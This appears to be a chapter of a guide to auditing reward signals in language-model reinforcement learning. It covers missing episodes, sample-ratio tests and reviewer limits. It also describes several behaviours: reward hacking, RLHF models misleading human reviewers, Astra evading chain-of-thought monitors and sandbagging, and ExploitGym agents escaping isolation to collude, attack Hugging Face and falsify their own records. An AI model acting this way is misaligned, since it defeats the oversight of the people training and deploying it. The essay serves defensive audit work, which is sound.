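Results from other experiments differ on which treatment is best. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found substantial benefits from leaving out unfinished answers at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 the policy mainly learned to write longer answers. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that penalties on unfinished answers introduce noise, but training with the penalties worked better in its last stage, where the limit was 32,000. On coding problems, *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out more of the unfinished answers made lengths grow faster towards the limit, and that leaving out all of them produced a quick gain and then a decline. The best results came from leaving out only a random share of the unfinished answers that had not started repeating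 themselves. Cursor saw no benefit from leaving out unfinished answers at small scale and did not adopt the practice (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

These experiments differ too much in their tasks, models and limits to support a single rule, but across them, leaving out unfinished answers tends to produce longer answers and sometimes more unfinished ones. A team that leaves out unfinished answers therefore has to track how many there are.

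### Counting every episode that started

The basic defence is for the training system to record every episode before the policy takes its first action, so that the record exists even if the episode later fails. The system then adds one final status: scored, invalid, timed out, cut off, crashed or still waiting for an outcome. The counts for each status must add up to the number of episodes started. In the example of 100 tasks, the log would show 50 attempts that ended in an invalid call.

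The Skywork report gives a formula that shows what to chart. When unfinished answers count as failures,

overall success = share of attempts that finish × success among those that finish

In the example, the first factor falls from 1 to 0.5 while the second rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so a team that charts only the second sees steady progress. *PAEC* (2026), which tests a training method with a 3,072-token limit, charts the share of cut-off answers throughout the run. The share started at about a tenth and did not rise, so the reported gains are unlikely to come from answers dropping out of the log.

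The team should break down missing episodes by task difficulty, because if failed episodes are being dropped, hard tasks will lose a larger share of their episodes. The difficulty labels should come from a fixed early checkpoint. If the team recalculates them from the current log, a hard task with nine discarded failures and one logged success will look easy.

The team must then decide how to treat a missing outcome. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies tasks where the agent sometimes receives no reward signal, and treats "unobserved" as a separate value from zero. For example, if a human supervisor leaves the room, the rewards stop arriving but the task hasn't changed. Most training code has no value for "unobserved", so the team has to either choose a number or leave the episode out.

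It helps to ask whether the policy can make the missing outcome more likely. The policy controls whether a tool call is valid, so an invalid call should count as a failure. *Search More, Think Less* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, ends the episode at a malformed call with a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong answer. That closes the loophole Composer found. But the recipe also drops some failed episodes, including those that reach the maximum number of turns, and an agent can reach that limit by continuing to search when it can't answer a question.

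The same recipe drops episodes that end in server errors, which is easier to defend because the policy usually doesn't cause the errors. Scoring these episodes as failures would penalise long episodes. If 1 per cent of tool calls crash the server, 18 per cent of episodes with 20 calls will crash, and 63 per cent of those with 100. Rerunning the task avoids both problems if the team limits and counts the retries. Without a limit, a policy that can crash the server could do so to get a new attempt whenever an episode is going badly.

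A team can calculate limits on the true success rate without knowing why episodes are missing. If 45 of 50 logged episodes succeeded and another 50 episodes are missing, the true rate is between 45 per cent (if every missing episode failed) and 95 per cent (if every one succeeded). That range is too wide for the team to report the 90 per cent rate from the logged episodes.

### The sample-ratio test

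Sometimes the list of starts is incomplete, for example when an app crashes before it sends its first record. Companies that run online experiments test for this by assigning visitors at random to two versions of a page, in a known ratio, and checking whether the log contains the same ratio. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019) describes a departure from the expected ratio as one of the most useful signs of bad data.

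Suppose a shop sends half its customers to the old chatbot and half to the new one, and the log contains 10,000 conversations for the old version and 9,500 for the new. The expected number is 9,750 each. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from expectation, each divided by the expected number:

250²/9,750 + 250²/9,750 ≈ 12.8

With a fair split and complete logging, chance would produce a value this large about three times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0003). The ratio alone isn't enough to judge by, because 100 and 95 conversations give the same ratio but a statistic of only 0.13, and chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 72 per cent of the time.

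Losing 5 per cent of one version's conversations from the log can reverse a comparison. Suppose the log shows that the old version made a sale in 6,000 of 10,000 conversations (60 per cent) and the new version in 5,900 of 9,500 (62.1 per cent). If the new version also had 10,000 conversations and the missing 500 produced no sales, its true rate is 59 per cent.

Microsoft's experimentation team requires every test to pass this check before anyone sees the results. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* gives the team's threshold as p < 0.0005 and reports that about 6 per cent of the company's tests fail. In one case it describes, a team at the web portal MSN increased the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16, and engagement appeared to fall. Some users had engaged so much with the new version that a filter classified them as bots and removed them, and the result reversed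 when their data was restored.

A training pipeline that filters out implausible sessions could make the same mistake with a chatbot's most enthusiastic customers. Inspecting the highest-reward episodes in the log would not reveal the mistake either, because the filter would already have removed those customers' sessions.

The Microsoft team looks for the cause of a mismatch by repeating the test on segments of the data, such as one browser at a time, because a fault often affects only one segment. A training team can do the same by task type, difficulty or tool. Running the test after every batch makes a false alarm more likely. At Microsoft's threshold, 100 independent checks have about a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one. Optimizely, which sells software for online experiments, uses a sequential version of the test that allows continuous checking.

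The test also needs a known ratio. Within a GRPO group the ratio is exact, so if the system started eight attempts and logged six, counting is enough to show that two are missing. A live product that moves all its users to each new checkpoint has no ratio to test, but it can create one by keeping a small random share of users on an older checkpoint. The test won't detect a fault that loses the same share of episodes from both checkpoints, because the ratio stays the same.

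### Late outcomes and outcomes credited to the wrong episode

The log may also lack an outcome that arrives after the training system stops waiting, and show a failure instead. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion system that learns from users' reactions. The system logs a rejection if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within 10 seconds, even if the user accepts it after 12. Long suggestions take longer to read, so this rule may teach the model to write short ones.

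The time allowed for outcomes to arrive can change which behaviour looks better. Suppose a pushy sales reply leads 30 per cent of customers to buy within an hour and nobody to buy later. A patient reply leads 20 per cent to buy within an hour and another 25 per cent to buy the next day. If training starts after five hours, the pushy reply has the higher logged sales rate, 30 per cent against 20, even though the patient reply eventually sells to 45 per cent. Every logged sale is real, and the errors are all among the episodes logged as failures. To find them, an engineer has to randomly sample old failures and check whether a sale came later.

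Dropping unresolved episodes instead of scoring them as zero creates a different bias. If users accept good code at once but take a day to discover a bug, a checkpoint released this morning will look better than last week's because users haven't found its bugs yet. The team should compare checkpoints after the same waiting time. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, but they expect future agents to work in the background for hours between responses. They expect feedback on those agents to be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

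A real outcome can also be logged under the wrong episode. Random mix-ups, like other random errors, mostly slow learning. For example, if two equally common behaviours succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time, and one logged outcome in ten comes from a randomly chosen episode, the logged rates are 59 and 41 per cent.

Many shops, however, credit a sale to the customer's last conversation before the purchase. A chatbot that sends every recent visitor a short "Any questions?" would get credit for sales that earlier conversations produced. Each of those episodes has an ordinary reward of 10 euros, the total matches the bank statement, and no episode is missing, so the sample-ratio test passes. An engineer can test for this fault by withholding the follow-up message from a random half of visitors. If sales are the same in both halves, the message did not cause the sales credited to it.

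Credit can also go to the wrong version of the policy. To save time, many systems generate episodes while training continues, so an episode may reach the trainer several updates after the policy produced it. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls this policy lag. In *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an answer that isn't finished within one training step continues in the next with the updated model, so several versions may write parts of one answer. This is a good alternative to dropping slow episodes, and splitting answers into four segments doubled the training speed.

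Du and colleagues found that training worked better when they treated every segment as the current model's output than when they tracked which version generated it. But a reader needs the version for each segment to tell when an exploit began. Otherwise she may attribute the exploit to the checkpoint that finished the episode when an earlier one introduced it.

### Do live users make hacking harder?

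Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live users, but is also harder "to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users have work to do and notice when it goes wrong, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add the condition that the reward must truly capture what users want.

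The argument has some merit because live use removes the difference between a simulated user and a real one, which models may exploit. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says, without giving figures, that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to raise its reward.

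But this condition assumes most of the problem is already solved, because a reward that captures what users want leaves little to hack. The condition did not hold in either Composer case. Users who got a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the annoyance could not lower the reward. In the second case, users may simply have answered the needless clarifying questions. Cursor caught that exploit by tracking how often the model edited code, which a team can do just as well in a simulation. Cursor doesn't say in its post how it found the first exploit.

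The log can also miss disappointed users who leave without complaining. Suppose a version disappoints 200 of 1,000 users and half of them complain, so the complaint rate is 10 per cent. The next version disappoints 300 of 1,000, but 250 of those close the program without complaining, and the rate falls to 5 per cent. To see that the second version is worse, the team has to count how many users come back.

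## When reviewers can no longer judge the episodes

Reading an episode helps only if the reader can tell whether the policy earned its reward. She may be unable to tell because there are too many episodes to read, a single episode is too long, or the policy's method is beyond her expertise. Training may also have made the output convincing whether or not it is right.

The number of episodes is the least serious problem. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model on 256 responses per step, for 400 steps in two of their three environments. One such run produces 102,400 responses, which would take one person more than four years of full-time work to read at five minutes each. A team can avoid this by sampling, because it learns as much about how often a fault occurs from 300 random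 episodes in a log of ten million as from 300 in a log of 100,000.

Even when reviewers sample only a few episodes, each one can be too long to read in full. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens. A reviewer can trace the recorded reward backwards through the transcript or have a language model search it, but either way will leave most of it unread.

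Extra reading time doesn't help much if the reviewer doesn't know the field. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know how a GPU schedules its work could study every line of a CUDA-L1 program without seeing why the timer stopped early. The team can then ask an expert, if one exists.

Convincing output is the most dangerous of the four because the reviewer doesn't know she needs help. When she can't follow a piece of code, she at least knows to ask someone else, but a persuasive wrong answer leaves her confident that she has checked it.

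### Wrong answers that people approved

The best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used models with seven billion parameters. It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward that imitates people's judgements, makes the model better at its task or only better at winning approval.

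In the question-answering task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, showed them the passage and the model's argument, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

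In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. In a pilot study, such reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. They checked whether it was actually correct with the full set, which averages 34 tests per problem.

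Training raised people's approval of the models' output by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often it was correct. The next table gives the share of wrong outputs that people approved, and the share of all outputs that they judged wrongly:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | All outputs misjudged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
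| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than random guessing, which would have misjudged 50 per cent. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

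After training, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Wrong programs written after training often passed all three to five of a reviewer's tests, while those written before training typically failed the first. This is unsurprising because the reviewers' simple tests missed the same errors as the reward, so they were not an independent measurement.

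Wen and colleagues warn that spot-checks may not reveal the problem, since developers can be fooled too. A reviewer who approves 70.2 per cent of wrong answers would approve ten in a row only about 3 per cent of the time if her mistakes were independent. But they are unlikely to be independent when one habit of the model causes them all, and ten answers with the same kind of invented quotation may deceive her as easily as one.

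### A fault in the experiment's own training pipeline

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They reran the question-answering training with the general reward model and, like the original team, saw the reward rise while accuracy fell slightly. They also found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of answers.

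That led them to the code, where they found two faults. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not determine whether an answer was correct. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of a passage that averages about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 88.6 per cent of the training examples as insufficient. Without that information, the policy could earn more reward only by arguing better.

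They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model with room for it, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70 per cent, and the reward no longer grew at the expense of correctness. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their control run doesn't quite support that. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the older model or the original prompts must also have contributed.

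The critique by Chandna and colleagues leaves much of the experiment unrefuted. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the model with the task-specific reward. On programming, they found that the pipeline truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. In a response printed with the critique, the original researchers say that truncation is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

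No one in the dispute denies that flawed feedback can teach a model to please rather than to be right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this happens with agreeing with the user, and finds that the reward's bias towards agreement predicts the direction in which the model's behaviour changes. The dispute is over how large the effect is in a well-built pipeline.

The criticism makes the experiment more relevant to inspection. A reward model that never receives the passage is the kind of measurement fault that reviewers hope to find by reading episodes. People who judged the resulting answers one at a time approved most of the wrong ones. Chandna and colleagues found the fault by counting letters and reading the code that fed the reward model, without having to judge any arguments.

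### Checking the measurement without understanding the policy

Their discovery illustrates the strongest defence of inspection, which is that an engineer can find a measurement artifact without understanding how the policy achieved the outcome. She has to establish what the instrument recorded and whether that matches the outcome. People built the instrument and can learn how it works, however capable the policy becomes.

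Reviewers can check a running time without understanding the program that produced it. Suppose a policy writes a GPU program too intricate for anyone on the team to follow, and the log shows a 40-fold speedup. An engineer can run the program on new inputs, compare its results with those of a slow, simple reference, and time the program with a clock that waits for the whole chip to finish. If the results match and the timing confirms the speedup, she can accept it for the conditions she tested.

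She can still miss errors on inputs she didn't try. If the program is wrong on one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have less than a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. She also has to keep the clock and the comparison where the program can't alter them. METR found that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions, and a check that relies on such records fails without warning. But as long as the policy can't tamper with the clock or the comparison, a sophisticated program is no harder to time than a simple one.

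A sale is even easier to check, because the team can compare the log with the bank statement. If the statement shows one payment of 10 euros, the log should show 10, even if the chatbot found a way of selling that no salesperson could explain. The statement won't show whether the chatbot misled the customer. Rewarding a misleading sale is a fault in the objective rather than in the recording, and the team would need other evidence to detect it, such as refunds over the following month.

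Impossible tasks allow an even easier check, because every pass is false, whatever the policy did to get it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that rewrites the tests of coding problems so that no honest solution can pass, and then counts the passes. A training team could mix a few such tasks into its evaluations, but passing them should not earn any reward in training.

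The defence fails when the episode is a research report. Suppose the policy reviews the evidence on a new battery material and concludes that the material will survive 2,000 charging cycles, and a grading model gives the report 9 out of 10. A reviewer without specialist knowledge can check that the cited papers exist, that the quotations are accurate and that the code reproduces the numbers. These checks are worth making because they catch the kind of invented evidence that people approved in the Wen experiment. But the report's conclusion may not follow from its citations, even if all 30 are correct.

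To find the error in the grade, someone has to know what grade the report deserved. For the sale, the engineer could find T in the equation R = T + E by looking at the bank statement. For the report, T is an expert judgement, so she can only check the grader by finding someone who judges reports better than the grader does.

More time can sometimes enable an ordinary reader to judge an episode. In the question-answering task, groups of three to five people who read without a time limit produced the correct answers, including answers to questions that people with three minutes often got wrong. A team that trains on graded reports should therefore read fewer of them and spend much longer on each, perhaps a day on one report instead of three hours on 40 episodes. Other outcomes become known if the team waits. For example, somebody can eventually charge the battery 2,000 times, but probably not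 before the next update to the weights.

If reviewers cannot establish the true outcome even with more time, expert help or evidence from later events, inspecting episodes cannot reveal the artifact. The team can still examine the grader for preferences unrelated to quality, as Wang and colleagues did with planted preferences in CHERRL, but it cannot tell how often the grades are right.

### Written reasoning and GPT-6 Astra

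Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. A reviewer who can't follow a long program may find a sentence in the reasoning that explains the program's purpose. This helps only if the model keeps writing down what matters, and recent evidence on whether models do so is discouraging.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its new flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, the technical document released with the model, which defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the change a "substantial decrease".

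Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its chain of thought. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out assigned sabotage tasks unnoticed.

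The same document also contains reassuring evidence. The findings on evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides a second line of reasoning inside ordinary text. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. However, if those flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less, rather than because Astra misbehaves less. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

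Losing the written reasoning matters less for finding measurement artifacts than for judging intentions. A duplicated payment stays in the records whatever the chatbot wrote beforehand, and written reasoning made little difference to the monitors in METR's earlier tests. Reasoning is most useful for finding the right place in a very long episode and for explaining behaviour whose purpose isn't clear from the actions alone. Reviewers who rely on it for either purpose should measure how well they do without it.

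### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

METR's investigation is the best public account of what happens when people have to delegate most of the reading. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task is to break into a program through one specified weakness. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

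ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents given impossible tasks looked for a general way to deceive the scorer to improve their scores. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. This was an evaluation rather than a training run, but a training team trying to understand a batch of suspicious rewards would have to do the same kind of reading.

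Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript, mostly to run copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated what they found, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without the copies.

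The model readers also made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, and the model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

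An early search for deception also missed the falsified records. The researchers discovered them while following up its results, then searched specifically for tampering. That search found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, but still missed one known case. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. A search instruction evidently has to describe the behaviour closely before a model reader will detect it, which makes it hard to find faults that a team hasn't thought of. CUDA-L1's model checker, with its database of known hacks, probably had the same weakness.

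The same readers may also share the faults of the agents they read. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not notice its model readers lying, but it is not confident that it would have caught them.

METR's best safeguard was to test how much of the activity it had seen. OpenAI had first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers took 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of those to the transcript of the agent that wrote them. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and estimated from a larger sample that the selected transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the activity, so even a careful reading of them would have missed most of the attack.

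OpenAI then supplied a much broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the model readers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and identified a likely author for six more. A training team can copy this test without understanding the episodes. For instance, it can draw 100 random payments from the bank statement and count how many have a matching conversation in the records that reviewers can search.

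### Will reviewers keep up?

Optimists can argue that reviewers will still be able to audit the rewards, even as they understand less and less of what policies do. They can point out that many rewards come from instruments, that a bank statement doesn't get harder to read as the policy improves, and that the models that read episodes improve along with the policies they check. Three people using such models took six days to reconstruct an incident involving 1,200 agents, and RHDA detected the exploitation in all six of its CHERRL test runs.

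The pessimistic view concerns tasks whose results no instrument measures, such as writing research reports, legal advice or long-term plans. If developers train policies on these tasks, more of the reward will come from graders, and the people who check those graders will need expertise that becomes scarcer as the policies improve. The models meant to read episodes in their place may make the same mistakes as the graders, and the written reasoning that both the people and the models rely on may become less informative.

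Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that run data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expect other companies to copy and extend the technique until people can't follow a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

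The optimists have the better case for timers, payments and tests, because checking these doesn't require understanding the policy. The pessimists have the better case for graded work, which becomes harder to check as the policy becomes more capable. To limit this problem, a team can often replace part of a grade with something measurable, such as whether another laboratory's data support a report's prediction. It can also decline to train on grades that nobody can verify.

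### Repairing the instrument or penalising the policy

Once reviewers find an exploit, the team can repair the measurement or use the reviewers' verdicts to lower the reward. The second option is risky because policies penalised by a monitor can learn to evade it, as Wong and colleagues found. Teams may still be drawn to it when the reviewer is a language model, which can read every episode and return a penalty within seconds.

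They also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors that made purely random errors matched or outperformed real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Real monitors make systematic errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

Whether cheating earns more than honest work depends heavily on how often the monitor catches exploits. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 35 per cent of the time, success earns 1, and an exploit also earns 1 unless the monitor catches it, in which case it earns 0. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of exploits, cheating earns 0.1 on average and honest work earns 0.35. If the policy finds a variant that the monitor catches only half the time, cheating earns 0.5 and becomes the better choice. On a task that the policy solves honestly only 5 per cent of the time, cheating earns more even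 against the 90 per cent monitor. This fits another result from the same experiments, in which easier problems reduced reward hacking.

Repairing the measurement works even for episodes that reviewers can't judge. If the timer waits for every stream to finish, an extra stream can't produce a false speedup, however the program is written. The team can rescore the affected episodes with the repaired timer, so the corrected reward doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion.

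Repairing the instrument also keeps the reviewers' judgments out of the reward, so those judgments remain useful as separate evidence, like hidden tests that the team never trains on. There is still some pressure toward policies whose episodes only look legitimate, because a team that discards every run its reviewers dislike still selects for their approval.

For graded work, the measurement often can't be repaired because no better instrument exists, so a penalty may be the only way to act on a finding. Penalties can work. With careful design, some of the interventions that Wong and colleagues tested brought reward hacking back down to its level before training. A team that uses a penalty should keep a second reviewer, preferably of a different kind, whose verdicts never affect the reward, and compare the two reviewers' verdicts throughout training.

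### Planting faults to test the reviewers

A team that finds no faults may have a sound pipeline or poor reviewers. To find out which, it can plant faults and count how many the reviewers miss.

Roth and colleagues have built environments that make this practical, though they use them to measure how often models cheat. They took 21 text games and gave the player access to files in which they had hidden opportunities to cheat. In Wordle, for example, one file contains the secret word. In Sudoku, the rules contain a bug that accepts a grid with zeros in it. A program detects each exploit from the player's actions, such as opening the Wordle file, so nobody has to judge the episode afterwards. Across 12 models, an average of 17.2 per cent of game sequences contained at least one exploit.

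To test reviewers with the same environments, a team would remove the detector's labels, give reviewers a mix of exploited and honest episodes, and compare their verdicts with the labels. The honest episodes are needed to measure false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every exploit by flagging every episode. The team should leave out episodes where the player opened a file but gained nothing from it. Roth and colleagues note that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and a reviewer who passes such an episode has not missed a false reward.

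Testing whether reviewers catch logging faults requires a different kind of planted episode. Suppose the team copies 40 conversations from the sales log, adds a duplicate payment record to each, and recalculates their rewards with the normal pipeline. It then adds the altered copies to a separate version of the log that only the reviewers use, so the policy never trains on them.

The reviewers then work as usual, without knowing how many episodes were planted. Suppose their selection by reward picks out 24 of the 40 planted episodes, and they recognise the fault in 18 of those. They then recognise 75 per cent of the faults they read but catch only 45 per cent of all those planted (95 per cent confidence interval 31 to 60 per cent). The selection rule caused 16 of the 22 misses, so changing it would help more than training the reviewers. A test that started with episodes already selected would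 not have detected those 16 misses.

The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of what the reviewers missed. If they found nine real double counts in the same review, and they catch real ones as often as planted ones, the log contains about 20 in total. If they catch only 15 per cent of the real ones, it contains about 60.

That assumption is the weak point of the method, because people can only plant faults they have thought of. In their experiment, Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The improved version did little better than guessing on wrong programs from the model trained with the two simplest tests, although nobody had set out to make that model deceptive.

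The models' behaviour varies just as much from one fault to another. In tests by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited planted bugs in 28 per cent of game sequences. They conclude that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. They also assume that the original environment is sound, so their method would not record exploits of bugs that were already there. A review could therefore catch every exploit of a planted bug and still miss the fault that the team most needs to know about.

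A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one. If reviewers miss half of the simple duplicates that a colleague inserted, they are unlikely to do better with a subtle fault that training has found. Catching nearly all of the duplicates shows only that they can recognise that kind.

Real faults from earlier projects are better to plant than invented ones, because nobody designed them to be found. A team can keep a private collection of the faults that surprised it and reintroduce them for reviewers who weren't there. Each fault loses its value as a test once it becomes well known. The extra-stream timing error would have been an excellent fault to plant before the CUDA-L1 results came out, but many people who review GPU programs now know to look for it.
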